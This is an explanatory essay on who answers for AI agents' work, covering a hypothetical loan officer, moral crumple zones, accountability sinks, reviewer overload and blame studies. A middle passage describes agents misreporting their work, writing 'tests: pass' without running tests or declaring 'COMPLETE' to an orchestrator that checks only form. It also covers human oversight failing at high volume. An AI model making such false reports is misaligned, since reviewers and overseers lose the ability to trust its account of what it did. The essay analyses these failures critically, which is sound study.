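# Moral injury and accountability sinks: professionals who answer for what AI agents do

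## What does it mean to answer for an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without approval for each step. Organisations that use such agents usually still have a named person sign off on the result. For example, a doctor signs the report or an engineer approves the code. This responsible professional answers for the outcome, often without having chosen the steps or having time to check them. Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have each described parts of this position, mostly from cases older than AI agents, and their terms overlap and sometimes conflict.

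A hypothetical loan officer handles small-business credit at a regional bank. The bank has given four AI agents most of the work on each application. One collects tax returns, bank statements and court records, another reconciles the figures, a third scores the applicant and drafts a recommendation, and a fourth writes to the applicant and updates the bank's files. The officer comes between the third and fourth agents. She has sixty files a day, and for each one she sees a one-page summary and a button. Nothing goes out until she presses the button, and the letters carry her name.

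A baker applies for a loan to replace an oven. An AI agent with the goal of completing the file searches the court register for the baker's exact business name. It finds no entry, so it takes the closest match, a judgment for unpaid debts against a different firm. The scoring agent then lowers the baker's score. The summary presents the judgment like any other fact, and the loan officer signs off on the refusal. A month later the old oven fails and the shop closes.

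The officer and the baker are fictional, but banks already use parts of this chain. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Customers Bank in Pennsylvania typically took 30 to 60 days to close a commercial loan and now uses AI to do it in a week, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). The baker's kind of trouble also worries people in the industry. Galletti (2026) warned in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal, and that staff may find the resulting weakness hard to spot while the agent keeps working inside the bank's systems. In the baker's case, no component broke down, and each agent did more or less what its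 instructions called for.

### Approving the outcome, authorising the steps

The four agents and the officer's button make up an agent workflow, a chain of work in which one or more AI agents carry out most of the steps. Pressing the button is the sign-off, the recorded human approval that lets an agent's output take effect. Authorising a step means deciding beforehand that it should happen, for example that the system should accept this match or give a court judgment a certain weight. Sign-off comes after those choices. The officer could have refused to sign, but nobody gave her the chance to refuse the match.

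*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which a self-driving car would change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal. That driver authorises one step and can check the mirror first, though Elish's point is that the driver still keeps all the responsibility. The loan officer also approves with a click, but hers covers perhaps a hundred steps, and she has no similar way to check them first.

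An obvious reply is that managers have always worked this way. Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, makes the case well in the Salon interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025). A treasury secretary sells bonds to finance a deficit without knowing how traders buy and sell them. The traders don't usually care how their trades settle, and the people who settle them don't care much how the telephone network runs. Everyone treats the level below as a black box, and Davies thinks nobody could get work done otherwise. So it isn't scandalous to approve an outcome without having seen the steps that led to it.

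AI agents take over work from people who could be held responsible for it. If a bond trade fails to settle, a clerk can tell the trader what went wrong, and may lose a job over it. The agent that picked the wrong firm can leave a log, but it has no duties to anyone. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats AI systems as able to have tasks but not moral or legal duties. If that is right, someone else has to take on the duties the clerks once shared, and the nearest candidate is the first person above the agent in the chain.

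That person has rarely designed the chain. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that a bank must establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene before it gives agents power. At the baker's bank, people other than the officer settled these matters, or failed to, months before the application arrived.

### Four senses of "responsible"

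"The loan officer is responsible for the refusal" can mean at least four things, and people arguing about AI often shift from one meaning to another. Porter and colleagues separate these meanings using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

The weakest sense is causal. Porter and colleagues count an actor as a cause if the actor's contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The false match, the scoring rule, the bank's procedure and the officer's click were together enough to produce the refusal, and the other three would not have been enough without the click, so the officer was a cause. By the same test, so were the agent that made the match and the manager who set the quota of sixty files. Nearly everybody involved in a failure has some causal responsibility for it.

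Moral blame requires more, and *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that it may depend on knowledge, control and whether the person acted appropriately. The officer did not know that the judgment belonged to another firm. Whether she should have known depends on what the summary showed, how much work a check would have taken, and whether she had stopped reading summaries some time in the spring. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame.

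Legal liability means exposure to a legal sanction. Some legal duties require only reasonable care, but others must be met whatever the effort or cost, so a court can find someone liable even when no sensible person would blame them. Companies can also be liable because the law treats them as persons, but no legal system yet treats an AI system as a person.

The remaining sense is owing an explanation, which is the most literal meaning of "answering for" something. The standard account comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. As *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes it, an actor must explain and justify what happened, a forum may question the actor and pass judgment, and consequences can follow. The officer's forums include her manager, the baker on the telephone, the bank's auditors and a regulator. In Hart's scheme, the duty to explain falls under role-responsibility,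 the duties that come with a job. Having her name on the letter is enough to make the officer owe an explanation, even if she was not at fault.

Applied to the baker's refusal, the four senses land on different parties:

| | Caused it? | Morally to blame? | Legally liable? | Owes the baker an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who signed | Yes | Only if she should have caught the error | Possibly | Yes |
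| Colleague who takes over her files next week | No | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Manager who set the quota | Yes | Perhaps, if the effect on checking was foreseeable | Possibly | In practice, no |
| The bank | Yes | Through the people who run it | Most plausibly | Yes |
| The agents | Yes | No | No | No |

Someone can have to explain an outcome without being answerable for it in any other way. The colleague, for example, did nothing and must still answer the phone. The manager may well be more to blame than the officer, even though the baker will never learn the manager's name.

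A person may also be unable to carry out the duty. Porter and colleagues propose that a role-responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the capabilities and support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The officer has instructions to review every file and clear sixty a day. If a real review takes half an hour, those instructions fail the last two conditions, and she can tell the baker only what she read in the summary.

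### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied how the press and officials assigned blame for accidents with automated machinery, including a reactor meltdown and an airliner crash. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people misattribute responsibility for an action to "a human actor who had limited control" over the behaviour of an automated or autonomous system.

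The term "moral crumple zone" deliberately reverses the purpose of a car's crumple zone, which folds in a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, and the technological system keeps its reputation.

Elish insists that this is more than scapegoating. Scapegoating requires someone to choose a scapegoat, but an operator can become a crumple zone by accident, because of how an organisation divides up work and records failures. Suppose a review at the baker's bank finds that each agent met its specification and that one person approved a wrong decision. The only cause left to record is "human error", even if nobody at the bank wished the officer any harm. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a person fit to bear responsibility in a bureaucracy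 needs both discretion and a reason to fear punishment, and that people in moral crumple zones have reason to fear punishment but lack discretion.

Because Elish's definition includes the word "misattributed", being blamed is not enough to make the loan officer a moral crumple zone. She must also have had too little control to deserve the blame. If she approved the file without paying attention to it, she may have had enough control. Commentators who use the term as a synonym for "human in the loop" overlook this condition.

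Applying the idea to loan files extends it beyond cockpits, as Elish invites readers to do. She expects that intelligent systems of every form can produce crumple zones, because they spread control among many actors across space and time. *Where Accountability Lives*, which traces human responsibility through software work done by agents, reports finding the same structure in documentation. But Elish's evidence concerns physical machines and public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and she sets legal liability aside. She also thinks crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. When harm comes to light slowly, as it did with a faulty radiotherapy machine in the 1980s, investigators may trace the fault to the manufacturer before the public hears of it. A bakery closing makes no headlines, and an auditor might not find the false match until a year later.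 Elish's cases don't show whether the auditor would be more likely to trace the error back to the agent or to find a log with a single human name in it.

An essay published by AIhub adds that operators, who take the blame when the system fails, also quietly correct its errors between failures. This work keeps the system from failing more often, but the AI gets the credit for it. Her accident cases could hardly show this. When the loan officer catches a wrong match, the bank records another correct decision by the workflow, which makes the next increase in her quota look reasonable.

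### The accountability sink

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies considers the same subject from the perspective of the person who gets the bad decision. He explained to Salon that an accountability sink is an arrangement that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner, so nobody can answer for it.

In Davies's example, an airline has given a passenger's seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The passenger complains at the gate, but the attendant can do nothing about it, and company policy does not allow the passenger to speak to someone who can. It is hard to blame the attendant, who is only allowed to pass on decisions from higher up. Some people shout anyway, while others walk off seething and perhaps write a furious review. In Davies's telling, this anger does not reach the managers who chose to favour Gold Elite members, and they carry on undistracted by the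 consequences.

Many organisations are rigid or annoying without containing a sink in this sense. Davies writes that a sink "has to break a link", a line that Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes from the book. It must prevent feedback from the person affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. If the attendant's daily report of angry passengers led managers to change the rule, there would be no sink, even though the passenger would still have missed the flight.

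Another essay titled *Accountability sinks*, cross-posted from the blog 250bpm, describes a credit company whose plastic cards had room for only 24 characters. Employees noticed that some applicants had longer names, but the business team judged that there were too few of them to justify a new card design and had the company reject them. In this case the employees' warning reached the people in charge, but applicants in good standing were refused without a reason and had nobody to complain to.

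Davies spent about a year on a book about how terrible accountability sinks were and what bad people managers were, then decided he wasn't against sinks as such. A judge who applies a written law also hands a decision over to a rule, and most people want judges to do that, because the alternative is the judge's own prejudices. A bank's lending policy can protect the baker from the officer's moods in the same way. Davies came to think that the broken feedback link needs rebuilding more than accountability itself does.

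### Nobody answers, or one person answers for everything

In debates about AI, the term has since gained a second meaning that looks like the opposite of the first. The writer Cory Doctorow did much to spread it. In *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* (2024), a post on his blog Pluralistic, he drew on the policy scholar Ben Green's review of rules that require human oversight of government algorithms. Doctorow wrote that such rules shift responsibility for the algorithm's failures onto the human overseer, and he called the result an accountability sink, citing Davies. A few paragraphs later he called the same overseers moral crumple zones, citing Elish.

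In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow discusses a summer reading guide, published by Hearst, that was full of books a chatbot had made up. The freelancer with the byline apologised and was mocked. Jason Koebler, a reporter at 404 Media, noticed that the same man had written nearly all of a 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had worked on such lists in a team of three, supervised by an experienced journalist and supported by a fact-checking department. Doctorow did not know whether anyone had told the freelancer to use AI, but thought he could not have handled the workload without it. Doctorow concluded that the man's real job was to be the AI's "accountability sink" and take the blame for its mistakes. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calls people in such jobs "meat shields" and expects companies to employ more of them, if not always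 openly.

So in Davies's sense nobody answers for the work, and in Doctorow's one person answers for all of it. Both can be true because blame and feedback are different things. Under what Davies calls a fundamental law of accountability, people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Shouting at somebody who can change nothing therefore holds nobody accountable, however much it hurts. The freelancer took the blame for the false titles, but he could not hire two more writers and a fact-checker, and nobody who could hire them learned from the first round of jokes about him that they should. Attention did not move from the freelancer to his workload until Koebler's second story.

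In one of Davies's own cases, which the 250bpm essay quotes, nobody was accountable for a decision, yet the workers who carried it out were still faulted. In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol Airport without import papers. The Dutch agriculture ministry had ordered the animals destroyed, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. KLM's management later called the order unethical, and said that the employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake" in obeying it. Davies observes that the system's only safeguard was a vague hope that people working in a shed would overrule the government if the results looked grotesque enough.

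At the baker's bank, the two would fit together like this. The baker complains to the officer whose name is on the letter, and she apologises and reopens the file. The bank records an officer error and sends her on a refresher course. The matching rule and the quota stay the same, and the following week the workflow attaches a stranger's debts to a florist. Blaming the officer helps break the link, because the complaint then looks finished and nobody has a reason to send it further up. Green makes a similar complaint about governments and vendors, who can advertise an algorithm as better than people and then, when critics object, point to the person watching over it.

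An organization can also do the reverse and keep the feedback while blaming nobody. At Google, where the 250bpm essay's author once helped keep Gmail running, engineers write a report on every outage, and the report may not blame any individual. The people who can change the system still hear everything. It is therefore clearest to use "accountability sink" for the arrangement that stops the feedback and "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes undeserved blame. An agent workflow can produce either one without the other.

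Critics of human sign-off usually believe four things. As agents take over more of the steps, the professional who signs has less control over the result. That professional still gets the blame. Bearing the blame harms them, in the worst case causing a moral injury, which means lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust. And oversight suffers, because people in that position check badly or stop speaking up, while those who could repair the system hear nothing. These claims are persuasive together, but each is a separate claim about the world and could be wrong. The bank might give its officer the time and tools to open any file she doubts. Customers and courts might go after the bank or the software vendor instead of her. She might feel sorry for the baker but suffer no harm herself. Or having her name on the letter might be what makes her open the court record and read it.

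## Why can the person who signs off often not check the work?

The loan officer has sixty files a day. If a proper review takes half an hour, she can review sixteen in an eight-hour day if she does nothing else. She can still sign or refuse the other forty-four, but without knowing much about what is in them.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) builds a general model from this kind of arithmetic. Its setting is software development, where AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests run on each change, and a human reviewer approves it before it takes effect. In the model, *G* is the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, and *H* is the rate at which a person can verify them. At the baker's bank, G is 60 and H is 16. While G stays at or below H, the reviewer can examine every change and can reasonably be held responsible for approving it. When G far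 exceeds H, the reviewer keeps approving changes because the procedure requires it, but relies on substitutes such as passing test results. A company can raise G by running more agents in parallel, while H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

### Authority without capacity

Earlier research on AI in hospitals used the phrase "responsibility vacuum" for fragmented duties. Romanchuk and Bondar define it exactly, using two other terms. Someone has *authority* over a decision if they hold the formal right to trigger it and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand the decision. Someone has *capacity* if, in the time available, they can work out what went into the decision, what the system did with it and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify making them responsible. Even an expert therefore lacks capacity without time, attention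 and access to the underlying material, such as the code or the court record.

A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when D has taken effect and no entity E had both authority over it and capacity for it:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

The formula has no term for error, so each of the forty-four files that the officer signs unread counts, even if most of them are sound. No one has to break a rule for a file to count.

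Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a vacuum is unavoidable at high volume under five conditions:

1. Decisions can arrive faster than any fixed number of people can verify them.
2. Each approval requires a formal act by a human being, such as a signature.
3. Nobody has the job of owning a whole batch of decisions.
4. The organisation puts more pressure on speed than on depth of checking.
5. Authority attaches to each decision separately, and not to the batch or the system.

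Conditions 3 and 5 are nearly the same. The argument also applies only to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong, such as releasing software or making a payment. A loan refusal is only partly reversible, because the baker can apply again but that is little help once the oven has failed.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding more automated tests, the usual remedy after a failure, can make the vacuum worse. Tests show that the program builds and passes whatever checks somebody thought to write, but not that those checks are sufficient or that the change does what anyone wanted. A reviewer who is short of time relies on the quickest evidence available, and looking at a green tick is quicker than reading code. Another test gives the reviewer one more tick but no more time, so the reviewer reads less. As the team gets used to this, its reviewers lose routine contact with the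 code, and H itself falls.

When G is far above H, even a perfectly vigilant reviewer has to rely on the ticks. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have studied in experiments. But Romanchuk and Bondar say the problem here doesn't depend on that bias.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a reviewer can properly check 18 software changes a day. Two per cent of changes are faulty, and a proper check catches 80 per cent of the faults. Her company then adds AI agents, and the number of changes rises to 90 a day. She checks 18 of them as carefully as before and signs off the other 72 without reading them.

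| Per day, on average | 18 changes arrive | 90 changes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Changes she checks | 18 | 18 |
| Changes she signs unread | 0 | 72 |
| Faulty changes that arrive | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Faults she catches | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Faults that pass under her name | 0.07 | 1.51 |

Before the agents, about one fault went out under her name every fourteen working days, compared with three every two days now. Output has risen fivefold and the number of faults she signs off has risen about 21-fold, although she is as careful as before.

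If *f* is the share of changes that are faulty and *c* is the share of faults that a proper check catches, the number of signed faults a day is f(G − cH) whenever G is at least H. This is (G/H − c)/(1 − c) times the number on a day when G equals H. The fault rate cancels out, so the factor of 21 depends on how good the check was, not on how error-prone the agents are. With the same growth in volume, signed faults would multiply by 81 if the check caught 95% of faults, and by 9 if it caught half. To bring signed faults back to their old level without more checking, the agents would have to cut their fault rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

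The example is harsh because it assumes that she picks her 18 changes at random and that a quick glance is worthless. If she instead glanced at all ninety and caught 40% of the faults, about 1.1 faults a day would get through. She would do equally well by choosing the 18 riskiest changes to check, if those contained half of the faults.

More tests would help too. Suppose new tests halve the fault rate to 1%, and the reviewer, reassured by them, now opens only 9 changes a day. The faults she signs off on fall to about 0.8 a day, even though she understands half as many changes. Romanchuk and Bondar can accept this because they don't dispute that tests catch what they are built to catch. A company that cares only about faults should add the tests, but it should then stop treating her signature as evidence that somebody understood the change.

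### What happened when output doubled

Romanchuk and Bondar say that checking stops working altogether, instead of getting gradually worse, once G > τH, where τ is a threshold that varies with the difficulty of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and the tools. They don't measure τ, and they argue that they don't need to, because for any fixed H some G will be large enough. That is true, but it shows only that people can be overloaded. The bank can't use it to work out whether sixty files is too many, or whether there is a sharp threshold at all.

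*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews) per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

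The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This looks a lot like a fixed H, with reviewers handling the extra load by signing off without comment. It isn't proof, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Silent approvals also covered about half of all pull requests both before and after the increase in load, so some signing without much reading may well be older than the agents. Reviewers also still commented on a fifth of the changes at double the load, so review probably didn't collapse completely.

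Faults are harder to see. The study measured quality mainly by reverts, which are later changes that undo earlier ones, and the share of reverts did not rise. In the invented example, doubling the reviewer's load would triple the share of changes that go out faulty, from 0.4% to 1.2%. If reverts tracked such faults closely, their share should have risen too. It may not have risen because the AI-written code was better than the example assumes, or because automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, made up for the missing people.

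As He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts also don't capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. A team may fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a fault that nobody has noticed produces no revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but without records of the underlying bugs, nobody can say whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new. The study is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it could have missed a gradual one.

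Romanchuk and Bondar ask whether the person who approved a change understood it, and we couldn't tell that from the quality of the code even if it held up completely. Late in the study, the company began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which at least avoids recording a person as the reviewer of changes that nobody checked.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a broader survey of code review at 224 organisations with AI projects. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use received a formal human review, and the rate for those with AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. The decline for other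 changes is what one would expect if both kinds compete for the same reviewers' time.

Some reviewers look harder at an agent's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. But reviewers don't necessarily focus on the changes a manager would most want checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI help closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

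All of this evidence concerns software. Romanchuk and Bondar extend their model to any field in which machines produce decisions quickly and individuals approve them one at a time. That would include the loan desk, though nobody has yet counted silent approvals there.

### Decisions that workers cannot look into

More time doesn't help someone check an answer if they can't see how the system reached it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about AI systems they used regularly. Six were physicians, five worked in banks, and five had jobs in which an AI system assigned work or steered decisions, including crew members at a multinational chain and a recruiting director. Each interview took place at the person's workplace and lasted about an hour and a half. The researchers sorted the systems by their position in the chain of decisions into three roles: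 assistant, arbiter and manager.

The physicians used the software as an assistant. It suggested a diagnosis or flagged something on a scan, and the physician made the decision and answered for it. They needed help with their own checking. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when its performance might suffer, for instance because of the image slice thickness or because a scan didn't match its training data. Experienced physicians wanted brief signals and less experienced ones needed the full reasoning, but the tools gave everybody the same thing.

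At the banks the AI was an arbiter: an automated underwriting system approved or refused the loan, and the banker told the customer. Lee and colleagues call the banker an "explainer-of-record". One loan officer remembered a customer who had referred a friend in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and denied the other, and he could only say he didn't know why and was sorry. The bankers needed reasons they could pass on, including what a customer might change to get a different answer, and a way to correct for what the system had missed. Two branch managers described bankruptcies tied to medical insurance or natural disasters where they judged from experience that the decision didn't fit the customer's circumstances, but the software gave them little room to record that.

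When an AI system acts as manager, its recommendation becomes the default. The recruiting director said that once the recommendation had appeared, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". These workers wanted to be able to question patterns in the system's decisions over time. A crew member wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar, and whether the system really based its assignments on speed or skill. He also missed the conversations with managers and co-workers that the software had replaced. A supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained that people who ignored the system's output broke things for everyone else.

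Lee and colleagues derive the accountability-authority asymmetry from these comparisons. In this asymmetry, a worker remains accountable for an outcome although the authority to decide it has moved to an AI system. They found it most clearly among the bankers. It differs from a responsibility vacuum, in which the person who signs may still hold formal authority and lacks only the capacity to use it well. The bankers had little authority or capacity and still had to face the customer. The baker's loan officer falls between these cases. She has formal authority because she has a button to press. But if she has to justify every refusal to press it and never has to justify pressing it, her position is close to the recruiting director's.

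The study is small, and almost everyone in each role came from one line of work, so it can't show whether the bankers needed explanations for customers because a machine had decided or because bankers have always had to explain refusals. The researchers did not interview the customers, the designers or the executives who chose the systems. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found that workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology also had to defend AI decisions they hadn't made, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to lending.

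Most of the systems in the interviews were also decision-support, underwriting or scheduling tools, not AI agents in the sense used here, so extending the findings to agents takes some guesswork. An officer has more to explain after a hundred-step workflow than after a single underwriting decision, but agents can leave a readable log of what they did, which the bankers lacked and would have wanted.

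### How responsibility thins from step to step

According to SmarterArticles, a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes as work passes from one step to the next. The baker's file illustrates how that could happen.

Suppose the engineer who let the first agent accept the closest match reasonably assumed that somebody would confirm it later. The second agent compares only figures, so it doesn't check a court judgment. The designers of the scoring agent assumed that its inputs were correct. The summary has no space for the word "approximate". By the time the file reaches the officer, the guess is presented as fact, though nobody decided that it should be. In earlier work, Romanchuk and Bondar called this "semantic laundering", in which a claim gains credibility it hasn't earned by passing from one tool to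 another. Everyone involved had some control and some knowledge, but only over their own part of the process.

The same thing can happen in software. Romanchuk and Bondar sketch an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents and decides when they have finished. It treats a task as done if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the declaration has held up over repeated rounds. A later component accepts any report containing the phrase "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test. If the change turns out to be faulty, the reviewer points to the passing checks, but those checks rest on the agent's own report, and the orchestrator checked only the report's form. Nobody in this process both approved the change and understood it.

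*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harm can arise from a sequence of steps spread across developers, platforms and deployers, and that auditing each component separately can't reconstruct that sequence.

Agents can also act faster than people can step in, as AIhub notes. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that organisations usually assign responsibility at identifiable decision points, and an agent may run several of these together into one continuous piece of work. By the time a person sees the result, the chance to intervene may have passed.

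*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. The user owns the output and is responsible for it, however many steps the agent took alone. Responsibility that became diffuse during the workflow therefore falls entirely on the person at the end of it. The paper suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried out the change and who released it.

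The picture of a cascade can mislead, though, if it suggests a fixed quantity of responsibility that runs out on the way down. Several people can be responsible for the same harm, and somebody chose to arrange the steps in this order. The result of Romanchuk and Bondar's formula depends on which decision it is applied to. There may be no one with both authority and capacity for the decision to refuse the baker. There probably is someone with both for the decision to give one officer sixty files a day, because the manager who set the quota could have worked out that, at half an hour per file, an officer can check only sixteen in eight hours. One of Romanchuk and Bondar's proposals is to give somebody ownership of whole batches, which would make decisions like the manager's easier to see.

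### Cheap output, expensive answers

Cost helps explain the manager's choice. Stanford Law School points out that producing one more AI output may cost very little, while accounting for it generally requires someone to look at the particular case. A disputed diagnosis or a denied benefit may need individual examination even if a system produced thousands of such decisions at once. A manager can cheaply keep up the appearance of review by leaving a named reviewer in place while the volume grows.

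The American health insurer Cigna offers an example that doesn't involve AI agents. Its claim-review system, PXDX, reportedly let company physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that pace, the loan officer would finish her sixty files in 72 seconds. Patients received a vaguely worded letter and then had to appeal. The insurer could refuse claims with little effort, while much of the work of getting a closer review fell on the patients.

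Stanford Law School proposes judging organisations by their "accountability elasticity", which is how much their capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as the system's output grows. It gives no formula, but economists usually calculate an elasticity by dividing one percentage change by the other. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers rose by 50% and pull requests by 210%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.24, where 1 would mean that reviewers had grown as fast as pull requests.

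The person who signs off may not need to be able to check the work. Most loans and software changes never lead to a dispute, so an organisation might manage with enough people to handle the ones that do. Automated reviewers can do some of the routine checking at little cost. But relying on disputes works only if the people affected can tell when something has gone wrong. If the refusal letter doesn't mention a court judgment, the baker has no reason to ask whose judgment it was.

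## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine fail together?

Suppose the baker does learn about the false court judgment and complains. If the loan officer is a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, people will blame her more than her control over the outcome justifies. Elish drew the idea from accidents with reactors, aircraft and cars. Researchers have since run experiments with imaginary banks, courts and hospitals. The results mostly support Elish's idea when a person made the final decision, but people readily blame the machine when it chose the harmful action.

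### Three accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automatic controls correctly shut the reactor down and started backup pumps. But somebody had left valves on the backup line closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it.

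The operators could switch pumps on and off, but they had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Elish doesn't deny that they made mistakes. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people hadn't failed.

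In 2009 an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a speed reading the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer stopped enforcing the limits that normally keep a pilot from stalling the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The plane was high enough to recover if the pilots pushed the nose down. But the angle became so steep that the computer rejected its own readings, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became plausible again and the warning came back. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

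French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish attributes this partly to the way regulators certify an autopilot, which counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, only the crew can have failed, even when the autopilot hands over a plane they can't make sense of.

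In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber had set up the car, a Volvo, so that its built-in automatic braking was off whenever the software was driving. Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact, perhaps at the monitoring screen or, according to police, at a television show.

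Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver could face charges. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury then indicted the driver for negligent homicide, as Avery notes in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

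It is harder to see her as a crumple zone than the reactor operators, because watching the road was most of her job. Elish answers that people are known to be bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that usually runs without them, so it is fair to ask whether anyone should have created the job. By then, Google had given up on cars that rely on a human only in unexpected or difficult situations, because it didn't think it could reasonably solve this problem.

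Elish also describes a case in which people blamed the machine. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six known massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting it hadn't, and the technician would give another dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed the harm to a "computer mistake". The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong except from patients' complaints of pain. The reactor operators and the pilots knew they were in trouble and responded badly, which probably made them easier to blame. The loan officer resembles the technicians in this respect, since nothing on her summary suggested a false match.

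Four accidents can't show how often people blame the wrong party. Elish chose well-known cases that illustrate her idea, and Avery calls her evidence anecdotal. Misplaced blame is also rather easy to find after a disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) sets out safety engineers' view that accidents arise from many interacting factors and can happen even when no component fails. If that is right, any headline that names one culprit, whether a pilot or a software company, is incomplete. To test whether people are biased against the human, researchers have to change the machine's part in the story and keep everything else the same.

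### Sharing a mistake with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments on how people divide responsibility within a team. Participants read that a two-member team at a bank had processed loan applications, and that an internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake. Half read that the team was an employee and a human coworker, and half that it was an employee and an AI system. Nobody learned which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 was an even split and 100 put all of it on the employee. In some versions, the employee was the participant.

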